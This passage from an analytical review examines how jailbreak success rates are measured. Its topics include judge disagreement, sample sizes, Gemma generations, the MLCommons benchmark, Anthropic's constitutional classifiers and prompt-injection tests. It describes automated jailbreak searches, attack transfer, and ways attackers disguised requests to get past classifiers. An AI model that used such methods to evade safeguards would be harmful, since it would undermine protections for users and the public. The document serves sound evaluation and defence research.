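Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge changes the results. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and applied three judging methods: keyword matching, a trained classifier, and the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. Attacks that translate requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to keyword matching and in 4 of 150 (2.7%) according to Qwen3. These attacks ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under Qwen3. The team read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna and found that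 31 merely translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal phrase nor any help.

Judges other than keyword matching can also be the outlier. For the fictional-scenario attack, the trained classifier found no successes, while Qwen3 found 56 in 150 cases. The disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, because nobody had independently checked Qwen3's accuracy in this setting, and some of the attacks used Qwen3 to guide their search.

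For comparing models, the results are somewhat more reassuring. Averaging each model's rates over the eight attacks gives:

| | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

All three methods put the models in the same order, but the size of the gaps is much less stable. Qwen3 8B is 29 points worse than Llama 2 by keyword matching and only 3 points worse by the classifier. A large difference between two models may well remain under a different judge, but its size will probably change.

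*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* checks six judging methods against human labels on two sets of responses. The first set has 400 responses from four models under five attacks, including refusals. The second has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, with refusals removed, and people labelled 73 of these as successes. Five of the six methods ran on the same underlying language model, so most differences between them come from the method. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, performed best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement.

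Accuracy overstates how well the weaker methods perform. On the second set, the judge from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes were real successes. The published figures imply that it counted about 85 successes where people found 73, a rate of 26% instead of 22%. It also missed about 18 real successes, so its errors partly cancelled out and its total was more accurate than its individual verdicts. The ranking of methods calls for some caution, because the researchers who built JADES also built the first set and may have used the same idea of success for both. However, JADES also came first on the second set, which other researchers built.

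*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models, and finds that the judges do little better than chance. Much of the gap between this result and the accuracies near 90% reported elsewhere probably comes from how the team chose the responses. People labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of these responses as harmful, or 22%, although the text gives the share as 78%.

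The judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the responses, which is the more useful result for comparing models. On requests without a jailbreak, one judge correctly classified 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The judges also shared mistakes, and on several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. A panel, such as the five judges in Franco's study of Anthropic's models, should therefore reduce individual errors more than shared ones.

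False positives also build up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report a success for about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts each, even if no attempt succeeded. This assumes the errors are independent, which they often won't be for similar responses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the team corrected for the judge's false positives.

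### How many goals a comparison needs

Suppose the goals are valid, the attempts match and the judge makes no errors. A fall from 8% to 6% could still be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of goals a tester needs. For the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to:

number of goals = 7.85 × variance of the difference for one goal / (difference)²

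The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. If the tester uses different goals for each system and tries each goal once, the variance is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.13. The difference is 0.02, so the tester needs about 2,550 goals per system.

Using the same goals on both systems reduces the number of goals needed, because goals that are easy against one system tend to be easy against the other. The tester analyses the difference on each goal, and the variance falls by twice the covariance of the two results. Suppose that out of 1,000 goals, 37 succeed against both systems, 43 only against the old one and 23 only against the new one. The totals are still 80 and 60, but the variance is now 0.0656, and about 1,290 goals are enough. Many jailbreak tests use far fewer. With 50 goals and the same variance, the smallest difference a tester could reliably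 detect is about 10 points, which is more than the 8% success rate against the old system.

Repeating each goal and averaging the results removes some of the randomness in the responses. If that randomness makes up a quarter of each system's variance in this example, five attempts per goal bring the number of goals down to about 780. It can't fall below about 650 however often the tester repeats them, because the goals themselves still differ. Repetition is also expensive, as 780 goals with five attempts each mean 3,900 attempts per system instead of 1,290. It mainly makes sense when valid goals are scarce. (The rate here is the average over attempts, not a best-of-five rate.)

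Attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so the 3,900 attempts aren't independent results. Treating them as independent would give a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.41 points for the difference between the systems, instead of the correct 0.71. The same problem arises when a tester tries several attacks on each goal. Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating the attempts at each goal as a cluster and adding the covariance between results within it. Miller found that they were about three times as large as uncorrected ones on one reading test with several questions per passage.

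*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to more than two models. Five generations make ten pairs, and each comparison has its own chance of a false positive. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore adjusts its results for every pair, including any that a researcher might not have reported.

An imperfect judge increases the number of goals a test needs, even if it errs equally on both systems. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the expected rates become 11.8% and 10.1%, so the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.7 while the variance grows. A tester using different goals for each system would then need about 5,300 per system instead of 2,550.

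## Tests on open-weight models

Testers can run open-weight models without a provider's filter, which removes the main difficulty in testing closed systems. Apart from the judge's errors, the measured success rate is then the model's own rate for those attacks. The downloaded file also stays the same, so a tester can run an old model and its successor in the same week, and anyone with both files can repeat the comparison years later.

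A test on an open-weight model mostly measures the results of safety training. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's safety work on that open-weight model focused on training. Google also released ShieldGemma 2, a separate image classifier, but developers decide whether to run it. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's documentation page for a model from the next generation, reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every content safety category, in tests without safety filters.

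Two testers running the same model file could still report different jailbreak rates because they chose different settings. For example, Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma 4, but an independent study of the model used 0. Many recent models also have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), 24.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses to jailbreak attacks were unsafe with this mode off, compared with 48.0% with it on.

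### Four generations of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested one model from each of the four generations of Gemma. A program searched for jailbreaks against each model separately, in three runs with different random seeds. Each run started from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and made about 10,000 attempts, building new attacks out of earlier ones. The program sorted the attacks into a grid of 288 cells by strategy, disguise and subject, and kept only the highest-scoring attack in each cell. A judge based on a small Llama model scored the responses. An attack counted as successful if the Gemma model didn't refuse and its response was harmful.

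The success rate is the share of kept attacks that succeeded, not the share of attempts or goals. Because the program keeps the best attack it finds for each cell, the rate is much higher than for the original requests and isn't comparable with another study's per-attempt rate.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
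| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Success rate after the search (mean of three runs) | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Non-refusals after the search (mean of three runs) | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Success rate of the 400 unaltered requests (one run) | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to jailbreak and Gemma 4 the hardest. Success rates in the three Gemma 3 runs ranged from 32.9% to 35.2%, higher than in any run on Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) or Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). The difference between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 is too small to interpret.

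These figures come from the study's November 2026 version, which corrects two errors. The first version counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing harmful. This made the success rates two to three times as high as the corrected ones but didn't change the order of the four models. The effect on single subjects was larger. The first version reported that attacks on copyright succeeded 100% of the time in every generation, but the corrected rates are 15.7% to 34.3%.

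The other error was in the statistics. Mitra had compared generations with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per model, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, all equally likely if the generation made no difference. Even when every result for one model is higher than every result for the other, the observed division and its mirror image both produce a difference that large, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The first version had reported 0.030 and 0.032 because a programming error left out some reorderings of the observed division. Mitra now makes no claim of statistical significance and recommends at least five runs per model. Four would be enough for a single comparison, with a minimum p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, but five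 allow a correction for testing both the rise and the fall.

The unaltered requests give stronger statistical evidence than the three searches. Gemma 3's rate on them is 6.1 points higher than Gemma 2's, about three times the standard error for two sets of 400 results. This is evidence about plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. The 400 fixed requests are a static test and show the same peak at Gemma 3, which casts doubt on Mitra's conclusion that static benchmarks would miss the rise and fall entirely. All of these results rely on the same small judge, and a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts that Mitra checked.

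Within the overall rates, results varied widely by subject. For cybercrime, the success rate fell from 83.3% in Gemma 3 to 1.9% in Gemma 4. For misinformation, it was 7.4%, 16.7%, 79.6% and 52.8% in the four generations, so Gemma 4 did worse than the first two. Misinformation and copyright were Gemma 4's weakest subjects, and Google's documentation page lists neither as harmful content. Google may have given the model less training in refusing such requests. In that case, part of the 12.3% may reflect a difference between Google's policy and HarmBench's categories rather than a failure of the safeguards.

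### Size, image input and training

Since no filter was involved, the differences between generations must come from the models and the way Mitra ran them. It is much harder to tell which feature of the models caused the differences, because the four models increase in size from 7 to 31 billion parameters, the last two accept images, and the training changed each time.

Mitra hypothesises that the rate rose because adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted the refusal behaviour the model had learned on text. Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest success rate, so image input doesn't always make a model easier to jailbreak. But it may still have weakened Gemma 3's refusals, and Google may have fixed the problem in Gemma 4. Mitra lists other explanations that the data can't rule out, including an unusual mix of training data, a change in how Google trained the model on human preferences,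 and greater capability, which might give the search more jailbreaks to find.

Similar swings can occur when size hardly changes. In the study that tested Qwen3-8B, the share of unsafe responses under attack was 21.0% for Qwen-7B-Chat, 64.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 24.4% for Qwen3-8B with thinking off. One generation can therefore be much worse than those before and after it for reasons other than size, though size may still have mattered for Gemma.

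Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training similar to Gemma 3's, with the thinking mode as a significant difference. But capability rose sharply. Gemma 4 31B scored 80.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 29.1% for the largest Gemma 3 model. Greater capability could raise or lower jailbreak resistance. A stronger model may detect a disguised harmful request that a weaker one would answer, but it may also follow disguised instructions that a weaker one couldn't interpret. Some of Gemma 1's apparent resistance may be a failure to interpret the attacks.

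A better design would test several sizes in each generation. Gemma 3 comes in versions with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, so comparing them would show how much size matters within one generation. The 27-billion version is also close enough in size to Gemma 4 31B to be useful for comparing generations. Comparing the 12-billion versions of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 would work less well because Google gave the Gemma 4 version a different architecture, without the separate image encoder that the 31-billion model has.

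More runs of the search would measure this Gemma 3 file's vulnerability more precisely, but they wouldn't solve this problem because there would still be only one file per generation. A developer needs to know the cause to decide what to change in the next round of training, but someone can choose among the four files without knowing it.

### Replaying old attacks on a new model

Mitra also saved the attacks from each search and sent them to the other three models. Between 1.4% and 7.9% of these attacks got a harmful response, depending on the pair of models. These results are very different from those of running a new search on each model.

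Fresh searches for attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 (33.7%) than on Gemma 2 (19.0%). But a tester who only replayed the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen a success rate between 4.5% and 6.7%, and would probably have concluded that Gemma 3 was safer. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, replaying gets the direction right but exaggerates the improvement. The success rate fell from 33.7% to 2.4% with replayed attacks, and to 12.3% with a fresh search.

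Replaying saved attacks makes the new model look more resistant than it is, because the search selected those attacks for the old model's weaknesses. The old model also faced about 10,000 attempts per run, with the program learning from each response, whereas the new model faced each saved attack only once. The 2.4% is a share of all the saved attacks, including those that had failed on Gemma 3, so at most about 7% of the successful ones also worked on the new model.

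Low transfer may not mean that the developer fixed the old weaknesses, because attacks also transferred poorly in the other direction. When Mitra replayed attacks from the later generations on Gemma 1, no more than 7.9% succeeded, although a fresh search against Gemma 1 reached 21.3%. Google can't have trained Gemma 1 against attacks found on its successors two years later, so most of the attacks were probably specific to the model they were found on. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that transfer depends on how strong a jailbreak is against the first model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. A new model may therefore escape old attacks because it differs from the old one, even if it is no more robust.

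Mitra's corrected study reports low harmful transfer between all generations. The first version, which counted non-refusals, reported transfer rates of 44% to 46% into Gemma 3 but only 14% to 18% into Gemma 4. Mitra now sees weaker evidence that Gemma 4's safety training generalised to old attacks.

Other models may behave differently. *REPRO* (2026), which introduces another automated jailbreak search, reports that attacks on Grok-2 often worked on later Grok versions with minimal adaptation. This doesn't contradict Mitra's measurements, because the paper gives no transfer rates and the attacks were adapted rather than replayed unchanged.

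A replay test shows whether known attacks still work, which matters because people share jailbreaks and many attackers will only copy them. A fresh search estimates what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the new model with a given amount of effort. If a provider reports that 95% of last year's successful attacks now fail, that is a replay result, and it gives little information about how well the model resists attacks adapted to it.

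Public attack sets have a similar problem as they age, since developers can train new models to refuse the published prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which rebuilt 30 published attacks so that researchers could run them together, warns that small or outdated sets miss newer kinds of attack and hide specific weaknesses. A fresh search can also become outdated. Mitra's program combined six fixed strategies with six ways of presenting the text, so it could miss a weakness in Gemma 4 that none of these combinations expose.

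### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight systems from different developers. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The team first sent each system 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 subjects. It then sent the same requests altered by known static attacks, and reported results for 11 of these attacks. An automated judge counted a response as unsafe if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gave practical help with it.

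Across all systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without attacks − share of safe responses under attack

The average gap, which equals the rise in unsafe responses, is 7.57 points. Because both conditions use the same requests, the gap measures the effect of the attacks on each system rather than how hard the requests were.

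The 7.57-point average combines two very different groups. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Maple and colleagues call this difference preliminary because they tested so few systems. It also depends on their cutoff of 31 billion parameters. They placed Gemma 4 31B in the larger group, although Google's documentation lists it at 30.7 billion. Its gap was negative, so moving it to the smaller group would lower that group's mean to less than 16 points.

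Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons. A system may fail to interpret a disguised request and give a harmless answer, it may recognise the form of a known jailbreak and refuse regardless of the content, or the judge may fail to decode a disguised response and count it as safe. The benchmark can't distinguish among these explanations, and only the second involves a safeguard working as intended. A tester could learn more by disguising harmless requests in the same way. A model that refuses them is reacting to the disguise, and one that gives irrelevant answers probably can't interpret it.

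Small gaps may also be due to chance. Each system's baseline has 264 responses, which gives a standard error of about two points when 11% are unsafe. GPT-OSS 120B's gap of 3.3 points could therefore be sampling error.

Even a large, well-measured gap doesn't show how much harmful help a system gives. Suppose system A gives unsafe responses to 2% of plain requests and 12% of attacks, while system B gives them to 30% of both. System B has a gap of zero and system A a gap of 10 points, but system B is much easier to misuse. The benchmark's results by subject show the same effect:

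| | Unsafe without attacks | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The rates under attack are fairly similar, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the baseline. The baselines also come from small samples. Each subject has 192 responses (24 prompts on eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is only three unsafe responses.

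The 11.08% baseline partly reflects how the team selected the prompts, which aren't a random sample of harmful requests. Starting from about 12,000 prompts, the team kept those that drew unsafe responses from at least two of twelve systems, then preferred those that most systems handled safely. This makes sense for studying attacks, which need some refusal behaviour to break.

The judge's errors are a more serious problem. On a set of responses with human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At those error rates, it would flag an average of 37.9% of responses if all were safe, and more if some were unsafe. The benchmark's rates are well below that, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses there than in the labelled set. How much smaller is unknown, and the usual correction formula would give a negative rate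 of unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for relative grades but advise against treating the rates as precise.

The systems were also less fixed than open-weight models can be, because the team used them through Together AI, a hosting company, rather than running the files itself. Together AI served Qwen 2.5 7B in a compressed, lower-precision form, and two other systems dropped out of the study when it changed its catalogue. Chauvin and colleagues also found most of their suspected silent updates at companies that host open-weight models. Testers get the full benefit of a fixed file only if they run it themselves.

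### Comparing two versions of a benchmark

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) had reported a Resilience Gap of 19.8 points for version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark. Across 39 open-weight systems, attacks reduced the share of safe responses from 79.89% to 60.07%. A reader comparing only the two headline figures might conclude that open-weight models had become much more resistant within a year.

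Maple and colleagues warn against this interpretation because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions. The mean gap for the smaller systems, about 21 points, is close to the old figure, which suggests that adding large, recent models explains much of the fall. Given the other changes, that similarity could also be a coincidence.

The choice of attacks alone could have changed the average considerably. Goel and colleagues found that two attacks greatly reduced safety and the weakest had almost no effect, but each attack counted equally in the score. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for several other categories. Adding more of the weaker attacks would lower the Resilience Gap even if the systems stayed the same. MLCommons would have to run the old and new systems through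 the same version of the benchmark to find out whether models have improved.

### How far the results apply to closed systems

The numbers from these studies don't apply to closed systems, even those from the same company. *Gemma* (2024) describes the first Gemma models as built from the research and technology behind Google's closed Gemini models, and Google puts Gemma 4 through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. But the Gemini models are trained separately, and users reach them through Google's deployed systems, so Gemma 3's 33.7% can't be used to predict a success rate for any Gemini model.

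Closed models may also differ systematically from open-weight ones. If providers with strong filters let their models refuse less, open-weight results could overstate how well closed models resist jailbreaks without their filters. The results could also understate this resistance if companies with closed models spend more on safety training.

Maple and colleagues postponed testing closed systems until later versions, partly because providers' terms of service may forbid it. They expect systems with filters to resist attacks better than models without them, and more so when the underlying model is more robust. Filters very likely do improve resistance to attacks they can recognise. A more robust model improves it further only if it refuses some attacks that the filter lets through.

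The Gemma results are evidence that newer models are not always harder to jailbreak, and there is no obvious reason why closed models would be an exception. The problem with replaying old attacks also applies to closed systems, probably more strongly, since an old attack may fail there only because the provider has updated a filter to recognise it. By attaching known filters to open-weight models, researchers can measure directly which successful attacks a filter would have stopped.

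## Tests of one model with its filters changed

A tester can measure a filter's effect by sending the same attacks to the same model with the filter on and off. Any difference between the two success rates, apart from chance, comes from the filter. This fills in one row of the four-cell table for two models and two filters. The tester can replace the filter with another instead of switching it off.

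The tester also needs harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero. A provider can usually adjust a filter's threshold to miss fewer attacks but wrongly block more harmless requests, or the reverse, so the fairest way to compare two filters is to set both to block the same share of harmless requests.

In a live test, attackers work against the guarded system and can see when it blocks them. In a replay, the tester runs the filter over prompts and responses from earlier attacks. A replay takes less work and can keep the model's responses fixed, but it can overstate the filter's strength if the original attackers never had to get past that filter.

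### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without an input classifier and an output classifier, both trained to detect chemical-weapons content. The researchers sent the model 5,681 jailbreak attempts, built with techniques left out of the classifiers' training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them.

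The team tested the classifiers on 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Because that is only about 19 conversations, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

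The 86% is high partly because the team had discarded attempts that failed even on a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusal training. The result with the classifiers may be slightly optimistic because the team chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, which appears to include the 5,681 attempts.

Anthropic had also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product. The attackers worked only on the guarded system, so their failure doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the classifiers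 and how much from the model's own refusals.

To separate them, the team took a random tenth of the participants' queries and tried them on several configurations:

| Configuration | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Model with refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Model with refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

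The classifiers lowered the success rate by 13.5 percentage points here and by more than 81 in the automated test. The relative reductions were similar, at about 96% in one test and at least 94% in the other. The success rate without classifiers was much lower here because the participants were trying to get past classifiers, and many reworded the questions so much that even a model with no safeguards rarely gave a harmful answer. The percentage-point reduction from a filter therefore depends heavily on the attacks used to test it.

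This selection probably also makes refusal training look weaker than it is, because refusal training is most useful against openly harmful requests. People who expect a classifier to read their prompts have little reason to send such requests.

During the live test, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. A replay would not have exposed this error. Anthropic later ran a public challenge against a guarded system, and a participant did find a universal jailbreak.

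### Later versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions with paid attackers, who this time had eight target questions. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
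|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a linear probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fourth version also needs only 3.5% as much computing power as the first. The gain in robustness is less certain than this gain in efficiency, because the guarded model changed along with the classifiers. The comparison is therefore not a test of one model. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little, because the 2025 work showed that the classifiers provide most of the protection.

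The number of vulnerabilities is also very small. If the first and fourth versions were equally hard to break, 14 vulnerabilities would still be split between them at least this favourably about 15% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. The team also changed the questions and payments when it tested the third version.

Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that made the third or fourth version answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A result like "no universal jailbreak found" therefore holds only for the people who tried.

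The same paper includes a cleaner comparison, in which the team ran different classifiers over about 7,000 stored exchanges. They first set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The best linear probe, which read the activations of Sonnet 4, left an attack success rate of about 1.4%, almost as good as a separate classifier built on the small model Haiku 4.5.

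Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe and classifier miss different attacks. The team chose the weights for each combination on the same data it used for scoring, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

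The fourth version's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The classifiers ran as a shadow deployment, meaning they scored real requests without blocking any. The rate includes every request they would have refused, harmful or not, so they would have wrongly blocked at most 0.05% of that traffic.

A filter can also reduce harm when it fails to block an attack, because the disguise needed to get past it may make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues asked Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer, as attackers had done to get past the older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

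### Known filters on known models

Outside researchers can do similar experiments with filters they run themselves. In December 2025, Xin and colleagues combined six filters with seven models, five of them open-weight, and tested them against ten published attacks. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

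They first measured both kinds of error on these requests without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged every request, including the harmless ones, so its results don't show that it can recognize jailbreaks. Without it, the study's conclusion that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack depends largely on o3, which wrongly flagged one harmless request in seven. All the filters would probably make fewer such mistakes on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in the study were designed to resemble harmful ones. But the jailbreak tests may overstate how well the filters detect attacks, since most of the attacks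 were designed to get past a model rather than a filter.

Xin and colleagues also report that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B resisted most of the attacks relatively well, but that the attacks that succeeded against them were stealthier and passed the filters more often. This would be evidence that filters and models don't fail independently. In the earlier example with crude and subtle attacks, the first filter misses 76% of the attacks that succeed against the model, but would miss only 45% if the model complied with everything. A resistant model fails mostly on subtle attacks, which this filter also tends to miss.

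This explanation is plausible, but the published pass rates don't establish it because they include failed attacks. An output filter has no reason to flag a refusal, so a model that refuses more often will have a higher pass rate even if its successful attacks are no stealthier. The results for one automated search attack with LlamaGuard show the problem:

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
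| Attacks that succeeded with no filter | 17% | 98% |
| Prompts flagged | 65% | 67% |
| Responses flagged | 28% | 81% |
| Attacks that passed both checks | 35% | 13% |

LlamaGuard flagged the prompts for the two models almost equally often. The pass rates differ because LlamaGuard flagged far fewer of Llama 2's responses, as we would expect if most of them were refusals. Llama 2's pass rate was 35%, but 17% of the attacks on it succeeded, so failed attacks must account for at least 18 percentage points of the pass rate. The share of *successful* attacks that passed is between 11% and 13% for Mistral, but could be anything from 0% to 100% for Llama 2.

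The figures in the main text separate successful from failed attacks only for Mistral 7B. The same breakdown for the Llama models would test the claim directly.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights (the parameters a model learns in training) but lacks the relevant safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it. The two forms are therefore a natural comparison of one model with different filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, its published safety report, specifies which form each test used:

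| Test | Form tested |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful and harmless requests | Both |
| Cybersecurity capability | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Resistance of the cybersecurity safeguards to jailbreaks | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Malicious use of coding and computer tools | Mythos 5 |
| Running an online influence campaign | Helpful-only version of Mythos 5 |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version |

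The tests of plain harmful requests come closest to a clean comparison. Through the API with no system prompt, 3.06% of Fable 5's responses and 2.91% of Mythos 5's were harmful, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers had no measurable effect, probably because they target only a few subjects and the requests covered 16 policy areas. The requests were not jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how the classifiers perform under attack.

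On the same requests, the Claude.ai system prompt had a much larger effect, cutting Fable 5's harmful responses from 3.06% to 1.49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%.

The 0.01% greatly understates how often the classifiers block harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked so that people could use it for other subjects sooner. The list of harmless requests may have contained little ordinary biology. Some blocks may also have gone uncounted because another model answered the flagged request, and such a fallback wouldn't count as a refusal. A tester who wants to measure the full effect on users has to count fallbacks as well.

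Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026 without changing the model, and reported that users had about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. It said the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either good or harmful ends), but it did not publish attack success rates from before and after the change.

In the cybersecurity tests, the model and the deployed system changed in opposite directions. Without additional safeguards, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious requests in a coding tool, compared with 95.24% for the older Opus 4.8. The test had only 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times, so the gap is equivalent to about three prompts. If the gap is real, Mythos 5 was slightly more willing to help with malicious coding.

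In a separate test, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. Fable 5's much stronger filters are very likely the main reason. Running the same attacker against Mythos 5, or against Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, would show how much the filters contributed.

Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test of software exploitation, where the cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99%). They did so after 27 turns on average, so the model may have given some help before the block.

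The card's automated audits for misuse are harder to compare. Mythos 5 went through about 2,900 investigations by two investigator models, covering many kinds of behaviour. Fable 5 went through about 440 by one investigator, which concentrated on misuse and had a limit of 50 actions. The gap between their scores would reflect these differences in the audits as well as the effect of the classifiers.

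Anthropic also released the next version in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 on the same attacks would therefore help track changes in the model with far less interference from filters.

### The same kind of filter on another model

The June system card also contains the clearest evidence that a filter's effect depends on the model. It comes from tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. This differs from a jailbreak because the user isn't the attacker, but the comparison works the same way. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without additional safeguards:

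| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | With safeguards | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 45.26% | 8.70% | 81% |
| Opus 4.8, thinking off | 17.44% | 4.11% | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 12.71% | 2.99% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8, thinking on | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Mythos 5, thinking on | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% |

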